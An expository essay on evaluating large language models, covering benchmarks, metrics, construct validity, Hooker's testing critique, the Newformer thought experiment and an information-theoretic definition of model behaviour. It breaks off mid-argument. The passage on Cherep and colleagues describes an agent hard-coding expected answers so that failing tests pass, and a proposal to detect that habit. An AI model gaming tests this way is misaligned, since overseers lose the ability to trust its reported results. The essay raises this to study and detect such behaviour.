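# Evaluating what large language models can and cannot do as a way of understanding them

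## Language models, tests and scores

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Well-known examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use through products such as ChatGPT to write, translate, program and look things up. The companies that develop these models choose the data and the training objective, but they do not specify what the finished model will do. Researchers have to find that out afterwards, mostly by giving the model tasks and studying its outputs. This is called evaluation. Buyers use it to choose a product, and developers use it to raise their models' scores. It can also help people understand a model by showing where it will work, where it will fail, and under what conditions.

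### From probabilities to text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function. Its input is a list of tokens $\mathbf{x}$, and its output is a list of scores $z$, one for each token in the vocabulary. The function has a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, written together as $\theta$. A further step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

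$$P_\theta(i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token gets a probability of about 0.73 at a temperature of 1, about 0.88 at 0.5 and about 0.62 at 2.

To generate text, a program repeatedly picks one token, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the function again on the longer list. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Because these draws are random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding and should remove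 it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One cause is the way providers batch requests.

The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It usually contains more than the user typed, because the company behind a chat product inserts its own instructions before the user's first message. Those instructions are part of the scaffold, which is everything that surrounds the model when people use or test it. The scaffold also includes the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the sampling settings, content filters, memory, and tools such as a calculator or a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses "scaffolding" more narrowly, for software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and interact with the world. It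 also distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

The boundary between a model and its scaffold is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as the model, and whatever evaluators vary as part of the background conditions, or test conditions. They place the tokenizer outside the model, even though developers train each model with a fixed one, because researchers have got better performance from the same weights by splitting up the text differently. They also accept the odd consequence that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold, with many model calls chained together, makes a new model.

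A claim such as "GPT-5 can do X" is incomplete without the test conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may store the weights at lower precision or limit the length of text the model can take in.

### Why abilities have to be found out afterwards

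Training sets the weights, and it happens in stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, the algorithm tries to reduce the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to each token in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, and the time at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions.

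Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers can train it further on examples of the outputs they want (supervised fine-tuning), and they can also reward some outputs and penalise others (reinforcement learning). The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers have used these methods to produce reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the final answer. The extra steps take more computing power when the model is used, but they improve results on hard problems, especially in mathematics and code.

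No one writes a rule for multiplication during pretraining. Training on a text containing "12 × 12 = 144" adjusts the weights to make "144" more probable after "12 × 12 =". The model could achieve this by storing the fact, roughly estimating the size of the answer or learning a general procedure. The training objective does not distinguish between these, so the developer cannot tell from the objective or the data which one the model learned.

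Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, describe how the transformer, the architecture behind most current models, gained the ability to copy text as a side effect of its design. A program that summarises articles has to copy names that were not in its training data, and in 2017 researchers built a dedicated copying mechanism into an older type of network to make this possible. The transformer can copy without such a mechanism because each step of its computation can use any earlier position in the text, a feature its designers chose largely because it ran efficiently on parallel hardware. Holtzman and colleagues also cite evidence that several architectures intended to exploit long texts often make no use of the distant parts.

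This picture has changed somewhat since 2023. Developers who reward models for correct proofs and working code are aiming at abilities they could name in advance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers as alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets a specification. But a specification covers only the cases someone thought of. Developers still have to find out how far the training carries over to other cases and what else it changes, and the same report still lists new capabilities that "sometimes emerge unpredictably" among the difficulties of managing AI.

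Secrecy makes the problem worse for outsiders, who often do not know what data went into a model, but openness alone would not solve it. Holtzman and colleagues imagine every company releasing its models tomorrow. Anyone could then inspect ChatGPT's weights, but nobody could yet explain how it writes a short story on almost any theme, partly because there is no good account of how anything writes a short story.

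### A multiplication test, taken apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic and tests it on multiplying three-digit numbers. Even this small test has several parts, and the field has a term for each.

| Term | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability or trait that the researcher wants to measure and cannot observe directly | Ability to do arithmetic |
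| Task | A rule that pairs inputs with correct outputs and should draw on the construct | Multiplying two three-digit integers |
| Item | A single question with its correct answer | 689 × 997 = 686,933 |
| Dataset | The collection of items | 1,000 such products |
| Metric | A rule that turns all the outputs into one number | Accuracy, or mean error |
| Benchmark | A fixed dataset together with its scoring rule, for comparing models | The 1,000 items, scored by accuracy |

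The researcher has to turn each item, such as the pair (689, 997), into a prompt, perhaps "Calculate 689 * 997 =", and then extract a number from whatever text the model returns. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the dataset covers about one eighth of one per cent of the task, and the researcher has to infer how the model would do on the rest.

The two metrics treat a wrong answer differently. If $y_i$ is the correct product for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer and $n$ is the number of items, then

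$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad \text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave 687,213 as the product of 689 and 997. This answer scores 0 on accuracy, but its contribution to mean error is only 280, or about 0.04% of the true product.

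The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. A hypothetical model that gets 590 of the 1,000 items right and misses each of the others by 280 has an accuracy of 59% and a mean error of about 115. A second hypothetical model gets 900 right but drops the final digit on the other 100, so that 686,933 becomes 68,693. If every one of those misses is about as large as this one, its accuracy is 90% and its mean error about 62,000. Neither metric is correct in general, since an accountant would want the second model, with a check on the length of its answers, while someone making rough estimates might prefer the first.

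Near misses can also help show how a model arrives at an answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined the probabilities that two versions of Meta's Llama 2 assigned to individual digits of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. Both versions predicted the first digit correctly and with confidence, but they could not predict the last digit, which requires only 2 × 2. A schoolchild working on paper finds the last digit first, so this pattern suggests that Llama 2 was estimating the size of the answer instead. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the pattern.

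The best-known scores come from Dziri and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy was 59% on three-digit multiplication, 4% on four-digit and 0% on five-digit. *xVal* (2023) specifies that the three-digit figure is "zero-shot", with no worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 came before reasoning models, so its scores do not describe current systems.

A model's test score also depends on the prompt, not only on the weights. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, reports a small demonstration in which a model multiplied three-digit numbers by two-digit numbers under greedy decoding. When asked only for the answer, the model got 473 × 45 wrong. On three further products, it got one right when asked only for the answer, and all three when the prompt described the component skills and included a worked example. Three items are far too few for a measurement,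 but they do show that the prompt can change the result while the weights stay the same.

The researcher could have chosen another task for the same construct, such as the school word problems in the widely used dataset GSM8K. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that word problems mix reading, planning and computing, so a wrong final answer does not show which of them failed. Bare multiplication problems isolate the computing but leave out much of what people mean by arithmetic. Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports a claim about the construct, and it is harder to establish for a vaguer and much broader construct, such as "mathematical reasoning", than for "three-digit multiplication".

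People use these words in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a set of tasks an "evaluation", and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing process. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance and asked the public, among other things, which terms the field should standardise. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

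### From one task per model to any task in words

Benchmarks are older than large language models, and they originally measured how well a model had been trained for a known task. Early neural-network researchers worked with toy datasets, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository later gave them a shared collection of problems in sorting and grouping data. ImageNet, from 2009, did the same for recognising objects in photographs on a large scale, and language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE (2019) followed. Researchers typically trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part from the same source, so they knew the task before they built the model. By about 2020, models were reaching human-level scores on some major benchmarks within a year of publication, sometimes by using statistical shortcuts in the data. General models changed the purpose of testing, because a person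 can give them any task that can be put into words, including tasks their developers never considered. Most current benchmarks therefore supply only test items and no training set. Their subjects have also widened, from labelling parts of speech to law, chemistry and graduate-level science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives scores above 90% for leading models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions across many subjects.

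### Two questions about understanding

Whether a language model understands what it is talking about depends greatly on what one takes understanding to be. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Machine understanding* with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations. EQUATION uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about which program understands better. Someone who thinks that performance constitutes understanding may favour LOOK-UP. Someone who thinks that performance is only evidence, and that understanding lies in a system's internal structure, may favour EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

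Whether people understand the program is a different question. Anyone with a copy of LOOK-UP's table understands LOOK-UP very well. She can predict its answer for every time in the table, and she knows that it has no answer for 2.5 seconds if the table lacks that entry. She doesn't need an opinion on whether LOOK-UP understands falling objects. The same evidence may still bear on both questions. A test at a time missing from the table distinguishes LOOK-UP from EQUATION, and Chen and colleagues note that it could justify crediting EQUATION with an understanding that LOOK-UP lacks. The same test also shows a person trying to understand LOOK-UP the limit of what the program can do.

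Evaluation as a way of understanding models belongs to this second inquiry, and language models are a much harder case than LOOK-UP. Holtzman and colleagues observe that researchers who have the weights can calculate exactly what any single artificial neuron will do with a given input, but cannot in general predict from this how the whole model will behave. They lack a description, at the level of the table's owner, of which inputs the model will handle and how that changes with the test conditions.

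## Finding out what a model does and making it do better

Most tests of language models rank them rather than produce a description of that kind, and developers use the ranking to decide what to improve. Computer scientists argued about this use of tests long before ChatGPT. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, compared most experiments on algorithms to track meets. A researcher invents an algorithm, races it against the known ones on a standard set of problems, and publishes if it wins. The race shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because the algorithms differ in many ways at once. Hooker called this competitive testing and thought it suited only to development. For research he recommended controlled experiments, which he called scientific testing.

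### Hooker's branching rules

Hooker's main example is the satisfiability problem. Given a list of logical formulas, a program has to find out whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes all of them true. Here is a small case with two variables:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$
- $x_1$ or not-$x_2$
- not-$x_1$ or $x_2$
- not-$x_1$ or not-$x_2$

Some of the best programs of the time solved such problems by branching. If a program first tries $x_1$ as true, the top two formulas are satisfied and drop out, and the other two shrink to "$x_2$" and "not-$x_2$", which contradict each other. The program then goes back and tries $x_1$ as false, which leaves the same contradiction, so no assignment works. The branching rule picks the next variable and the value to try first. Hooker suspected that this rule was a key to the programs' success.

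Contests between satisfiability programs could not show the effect of any single idea, because each entrant put all their best ideas into one program. Hooker and a colleague instead put different branching rules into plain programs, so that each rule's effect would be visible. They tested two explanations of why some rules work better. A good rule might choose the branch most likely to have a solution, or it might simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. They modeled each explanation mathematically and derived predictions about which rules would do best. The experiments refuted the predictions based on likely solutions and agreed with those based on simplification.

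Judged only by speed, this study contributed nothing, since other researchers had already published faster programs. Hooker recommended counting the branching points a program visits instead, because both explanations concern the size of the search. Running time was the wrong measure because it also depends on the machine and the programmer's skill.

He also distrusted standard test problems. A problem usually enters the standard set because somebody's algorithm did well on it. Researchers then judge later algorithms by the same set, so a method with different strengths looks like a failure. Hooker proposed a factorial design instead, in which the experimenter lists the factors that might matter, such as problem size and formula density, and generates a batch of problems for every combination. She can then see what one factor does while the others stay constant.

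These problems are deliberately unrealistic, but a random sample would be worse. Researchers had found that random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is close to a critical value. But practical problems with the same ratio vary wildly in difficulty, apparently because they contain structures that almost never occur at random. Experimenters won't learn that these structures matter unless they include them on purpose.

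Hooker could change one rule in a program and leave the rest alone. A language model has no line of code for arithmetic or translation that someone could replace, but an experimenter can keep the weights fixed and change one thing about the input. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) calls this prompt science and distinguishes it from prompt engineering, the search for the wording that gets the best result.

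One of their examples concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns A into D. After an early exploration of GPT-4 suggested many surprising abilities, McCoy and colleagues tested how far such abilities extended. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. A prompt engineer might have found a wording that raised the average score without noticing either pattern.

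### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues illustrate the difference between scores and understanding with an extreme thought experiment, published in 2023 and again in the 2025 journal version. In it, a company releases a new pretrained model, the Newformer, which outperforms every transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks. Independent laboratories confirm the results, even on brand-new benchmarks, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation.

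The Newformer's architecture is completely different from the transformer's. It has no attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier positions in a text. Some of its components are non-differentiable, so researchers cannot use calculus to work out how a small change in them would affect the output. Many tools for looking inside transformers would be useless here because they rely on attention patterns or on that kind of calculation.

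Researchers also cannot retrain the model to test how its training data affects it. The composition of the data is public, but training cost so much that no laboratory can afford to repeat it, including the one that did it. Researchers therefore cannot leave out the legal texts, for example, and see whether the model gets worse at law. They cannot run the experiment on a smaller version either, because smaller versions lack the original's performance and interesting behaviours. They can only give the finished model text and study how it responds.

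Before the transformer, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and used "gates" to control what they retained. Researchers developed ways to visualise the gates, but transformers have none, and Holtzman and colleagues note that the field moved on without explaining how the recurrent models worked. High test scores did not explain the early transformers either. Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* recalls that BERT, a transformer from 2018 with over 100 million parameters, did very well on language benchmarks although it was not clear why. Some researchers went on comparing scores, while others began to study BERT itself.

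The premise about cost is close to the truth for nearly everyone except the companies that build models, which can train variants of them even if they cannot repeat their largest training runs at will. The premise about small copies holds for some abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. An experiment on the smallest model would have revealed little about how the largest one adds. However, some jumps of this kind become gradual when researchers give credit for near misses.

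Users who saw only the Newformer's scores would not know how it solves the problems, where it will fail, or what else it can do. Holtzman and colleagues compare this to a table of a bicycle's speeds, which does not reveal its gears. Some programs have done well on language benchmarks by using crude methods. In the dataset SNLI, a program reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, but researchers found that programs could solve it while seeing only the second sentence. Translation systems that work well on familiar material often produce completely irrelevant sentences when the subject changes.

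A benchmark is also a poor way to find an ability that nobody has thought of. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would write a summary if "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") followed an article. Researchers discovered this by reading what the model wrote, and only afterwards tested it on benchmarks.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, state the general problem for agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools. Let $\pi$ be an agent's policy (how it chooses its actions), $M(\pi)$ its score, and $\phi(\pi)$ some property that interests us, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if there are two policies for which

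$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B).$$

Suppose two agents repair a program and both repairs pass every test. Agent A hard-coded the expected answers for the failing cases, while agent B corrected the underlying error. To tell them apart, we need another measurement on which they differ, such as how the edits change the program's structure. Cherep and colleagues also give a real case from robotics. Some very simple walking controllers produce a fixed rhythm and ignore the robot's sensors, yet are competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors become noisy, the learned controllers get much worse and the simple ones keep working.

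Holtzman and colleagues would start studying the Newformer with questions that apply to any model that produces text. Does it repeat phrases more often than its training data does? How many examples does it need in the prompt to perform at its best? Does it tend to copy a passage when asked to paraphrase it? Answering these questions doesn't require attention patterns or a second training run.

### The two aims side by side

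| | Making a model do better | Finding out what a model does |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does this version beat the last one, or a competitor's? | What does the model do with which inputs, and why does that vary? |
| Choice of tests | Standard tasks that resemble the intended use and stay the same between versions | Tasks that vary one factor at a time, even if no user would ever set them |
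| What a failure is worth | It is a fault to repair, or a reason to drop the idea | It can be the main result, if it shows where an ability ends |
| When the work is finished | When the model meets its target or has to ship | When the description predicts results on new inputs; then there is more to describe |
| Who can do it | Mainly people who can train the model, though users can improve prompts and tools | Anyone with stable access to the model, including people who could never train one |

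A developer who has just changed the training data needs to know whether anything broke. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that for this purpose the absolute score matters less than how it changes over time. Even a poorly understood test can be useful to her if its score reliably drops when the model gets worse. But an investigator who wants to describe the model's reasoning needs to know what the test measures.

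The entry about failure goes back to Hooker, who wanted journals to publish studies of algorithms that are "miserable failures" when the failure teaches something. Describing models also has no natural end. Holtzman and colleagues guess that, if all progress had stopped in 2023, cataloguing the general principles in the behaviour of the models already released would have taken decades.

This kind of research requires stable access to models. A company can change a model behind its web service without announcing it. Companies also often correct undesirable behaviour once people have pointed it out, so publishing an experiment may change the result of the next one. Holtzman and colleagues therefore regard openly released models, which anyone can store and rerun, as a prerequisite for their programme.

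### Five points on a mathematics benchmark

Suppose a company's old model solved 350 of the 500 problems on a mathematics benchmark and its new model solves 375, raising the score from 70% to 75%. Developers and investigators would both want to run the test again, since chance alone can change a score.

If the gain holds up, the developer checks that the new model has not become worse at programming or translation, or too expensive to run. She then compares the two models' answers problem by problem. The new model might solve 60 problems that the old one missed and miss 35 that the old one solved. She studies those 35 for a fault she can repair. If she changed several things about the training, she may train versions that each leave out one change to find out which one helped. She keeps the useful change and tries to gain another five points.

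The investigator wants to know what the new model does differently. It might calculate more accurately, plan longer solutions, or write more before it answers. It might also have learned to put its answers in the format the scoring program expects. These explanations predict different results, so he can write new problems to tell them apart. The problems use numbers of three lengths and require solutions of three lengths, and he gives each problem with and without a calculator. That makes 18 combinations. With 50 problems per combination, he needs 900 runs per model.

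If the improvement comes from better calculation, the gap between the models should grow with the length of the numbers and disappear when both have a calculator. If it comes from better planning, the gap should grow with the number of steps, and the calculator should make little difference. He can test the effect of writing more by giving both models the same length limit, and the effect of format by having a person read the answers.

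If the gap appears only with long numbers and vanishes with the calculator, the investigator can predict that a teacher who uses the model for word problems with small numbers will notice no improvement. He could not have predicted this from the benchmark score alone. His finding also helps the developer, because a calculator might have given her the same gain without any training. But he still does not know which change to the training data improved the calculation. The developer can find out much more easily because she can train the model again.

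### Understanding what one cannot build

That advantage is the basis of an old engineering objection that people understand only what they can build. In *Changing the nature of AI research*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati (2022) wrote that the field had moved far from this ideal. He thought the study of large trained models was becoming an "ersatz natural science", in which researchers observe what a system seems able to do and are content without proofs. Engineers do not normally work like this, and he noted that civil engineers would not celebrate finding that a bridge could do something they had not designed it to do.

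Kambhampati saw a drawback in this change. Computer scientists have traditionally wanted programs that are correct by construction, and he thought large trained models were unlikely to support guarantees about accuracy or fairness. He recalled a 2003 lecture about complicated handwritten software, in which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport feared that basing computing on biology instead of logic would lead to a world of "homeopathy and faith healing".

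Hooker's own standard gives the objection some force. He could compare programs that differed in one rule because he could write the programs. The closest equivalent for a language model is to train it twice with one difference in the data. If outsiders cannot do this, perhaps they can only collect curious examples of what models do.

A claim about how inputs affect a model's performance can be tested without retraining the model. A researcher can test whether GPT-4 does worse when a cipher has an unusual shift by changing the shift and keeping everything else the same. This does not show whether GPT-4 does worse because unusual shifts were rare in its training data. The pattern in the results suggests that explanation, but the common shifts also differ from the rest in other ways. A shift of 13, for example, is its own inverse, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. The direct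 test would be to train a model on data in which a shift of 5 is common.

Holtzman and Tan reply more aggressively to colleagues who think that a real contribution requires training a model. They say this confuses the prestige of training with its scientific value, and they credit prompting with the discovery of nearly every major capability of language models. That gives prompting too much credit, since someone had to train the models first. But their best example shows that an important finding doesn't require new training. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved results in mathematics, and developers only later trained models to produce such steps by default.

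Between prompting and full retraining, outsiders can also train a small model from scratch or continue training a large one whose weights are public. Small models are informative when they share the behaviour in question, but small Newformer models do not. Further training shows what new data does to a finished model, but not how the original data produced its existing abilities. The objection still applies to claims about pretraining, and the companies that train the largest models hold most of the evidence.

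### Behaviour without mechanism

Another complaint is that even an accurate list of what a model does explains nothing. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes phenomenal models, which describe a phenomenon, from explanatory models, which identify the parts and activities that produce it. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Craver and Kaplan require at least some elements of an explanation to correspond to real components and causal relations in the system. The finding about ciphers does not meet this requirement because it mentions no components of GPT-4.

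Krakauer and colleagues similarly argue that an ability should be called "emergent" only if, besides performing well, the network contains new, simplified representations that account for the performance. A calculator is very good at arithmetic, but its engineers supplied the methods, and it cannot turn them into new ones.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such internal structure, and they have had some clear successes. Nanda and colleagues fully worked out how small transformers perform modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The networks convert the numbers into rotations around a circle. Zhong and colleagues then showed that networks can learn more than one procedure for modular addition, so correct answers alone would not reveal which one a network had learned.

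But interpretability researchers have to know what they are trying to explain. For example, they studied the transformer's unplanned ability to copy text and found the attention heads (small units within the attention mechanism) that do the copying. This led them to induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns and appear to produce in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues contrast this with research that began with the model's internals. Several groups noticed that the internal representations of words in large models point in similar directions, took this for a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggested that it may be harmless or even helpful.

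*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a way to sort out this dispute by classifying explanations according to their level of organisation, their mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalise. It applies the scheme to in-context learning and to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new cases long after it has memorised its training examples. A behavioural account of in-context learning might describe how accuracy changes with the number of examples in the prompt. Such an account concerns the whole model after training and may hold for many architectures. An account based on induction heads concerns particular components and applies only to models that have them. An account of grokking has to follow the network through training, because that is when the change happens.

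These accounts answer different questions, and a more detailed one is not always more useful. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of fluid dynamics, which predicts how a liquid will flow without following each molecule. A good behavioural description could likewise predict a model's failures without mentioning its neurons. But showing that the model contains a particular representation or procedure requires looking inside it, which has so far been much harder for large models than for small ones.

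### One test, two uses

The same person may want both to understand a model and to improve it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and classifies evaluators as researchers, deployers or regulators. It defines researchers as people whose motive is "understanding and improving" AI systems, which puts both aims into one category. When it classifies the reasons for an evaluation, however, it separates understanding from comparison and adds assurance, the attempt to establish when a system is reliable or how badly it can behave.

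One set of test questions can serve more than one of these purposes, but designing it well for all of them is hard. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that speed and detailed diagnosis are priorities in evaluations for development, standard conditions in those for choosing a product, and a basis in theory in those for research. In the mathematics example, the developer wants to keep her 500 problems unchanged so that she can compare next month's model with this month's, but the investigator has to write new problems as soon as he has a new hypothesis.

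Cherep and colleagues accept the overlap and want to use it. They propose that developers run a behavioural test to find what the score misses, such as an agent's habit of writing in the expected answers. Developers then turn that finding into a training signal or a constraint, retrain the agent, and repeat the test to see whether the habit has gone. Understanding the agent and improving it still need different evidence, since a higher score after retraining would not show that the agent had stopped cheating.

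People who call for a science of evaluation disagree about how separate it should be from engineering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) quotes the 2019 founding statement of "machine behaviour", which proposed to study intelligent machines "not as engineering artifacts" but as actors with their own patterns of behaviour. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) builds on that proposal but includes optimisation among the uses of its findings. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want evaluators to borrow measurement methods from the social sciences, partly so that people outside machine learning can help debate what a test should measure.

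Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical science in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Drawing on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, where safety testing has had longer to develop, they call for measures that apply to real-world performance, repeated refinement of those measures, and institutions to maintain them. This is closest to what Burden and colleagues call assurance. A regulator may need to know how often a system fails in a hospital, even if no one can explain the failures. Hooker's controlled experiments would not provide that number, because their problems are deliberately unrealistic, but they could help the regulator decide which conditions to include when measuring it.

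## What a behaviour is and how behaviours are found

Investigators aim to describe a model through many separate claims, such as "GPT-4 decodes common ciphers better than rare ones". Each claim describes a behaviour, a regularity in the model's outputs that lets us predict some feature of the output from the input. Holtzman and colleagues defined this idea formally, which helps explain why some claims about a model are worth more than others.

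### A rule that predicts the output

They write a generative model as a function

$$M: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{R} \to \mathcal{Y},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains the possible inputs, $\mathcal{R}$ is a source of randomness (such as the draws that pick each token) and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the possible outputs. A behaviour is a simpler function

$$B: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of features that an output might have. One of their examples is a rule that takes a prompt and predicts whether the model's text will eventually get stuck in a loop, repeating the same words. The rule uses only the prompt.

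A good rule reduces our uncertainty about the output. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Holtzman and colleagues measure the worth of a behaviour by its mutual information with the model's output:

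$$I_D\big(M(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{R});B(\mathbf{X})\big) = H_D\big(M(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{R})\big) - H_D\big(M(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{R}) \mid B(\mathbf{X})\big).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the output before applying the rule, and the second is the uncertainty after applying it. The subscript $D$ is the distribution of inputs and random draws, so the same rule can reduce uncertainty a lot for one collection of prompts and not at all for another.

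This measure is not enough on its own. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, as it should under greedy decoding, no rule can carry more information than a complete copy of the model. Someone with the copy can predict every output, but only by running it on each input. She is no better off than she was with the original, and she still cannot say in advance which kinds of input will cause trouble.

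Holtzman and colleagues therefore set the information against the length of the rule. They look for the behaviour that minimises

$$|C(B)| + \alpha H_D\big(M(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{R}) \mid B(\mathbf{X})\big),$$

where $|C(B)|$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and $\alpha$ sets how much the remaining uncertainty counts. A copy of a model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits. A rule that fits into a sentence of 100 characters takes about 800.

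This penalty does not always exclude the copy. If the one-sentence rule leaves 100 bits of uncertainty about each answer, the formula again ranks the copy above the rule once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.1 billion. Holtzman and colleagues also want a behaviour to point to regularities from which people can form new hypotheses about the model. The formula leaves out this requirement, and a copy does not meet it.

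### One cipher, in bits

An experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* illustrates the definition. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and that internet users use to hide spoilers. They prepared three sets of sentences. The first contained 100 ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they kept the first and last words of these sentences in place and shuffled the rest, giving "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

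The cipher shifts each letter by 13 places whatever the sentence means, so anyone who shifts the letters back will decode ordinary and shuffled sentences equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

The definition measures information about the whole output, but the same calculation works for a single feature, such as whether the answer is correct. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ordinary and shuffled sentences. GPT-4's overall accuracy is then 32%, and the uncertainty about any one answer is $h(0.32)$, or about 0.90 bits. If we know which kind of sentence it is, the uncertainty is $h(0.51)$ for half of the items and $h(0.13)$ for the other half. The rule "ordinary sentences succeed more often" is therefore worth

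$$h(0.32) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(0.51) + h(0.13)\big] = 0.9044 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9997 + 0.5574) \approx 0.126 \text{ bits}.$$

That is about 14% of the original uncertainty. The rule barely improves predictions of whether each answer is right. Always predicting failure would be correct 68% of the time, and predicting success only for the ordinary sentences would be correct 69% of the time. The rule is more useful for deciding which answers to check, because a decoded message that reads strangely is far more likely than average to contain a mistake.

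The value of the rule also depends on what people ask. If 99% of a user's messages are ordinary sentences, knowing the class of each message removes less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty, even though GPT-4 itself hasn't changed. If every possible input were equally likely, nearly all inputs would be gibberish, and a rule that mentions meaning or grammar might be worthless. Holtzman and colleagues, who consider this case, think that explaining a model on such inputs is closer to reverse-engineering it.

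### Predicting the mistakes

McCoy and colleagues found the effect by starting from the task that shaped the model, predicting the next word of internet text, and asking what tendencies it would produce, rather than by trying puzzles at random. They compare this to reasoning in biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again, so they should have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on stored seeds, and experiments have found that they do.

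Their argument about the cipher uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to finding the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

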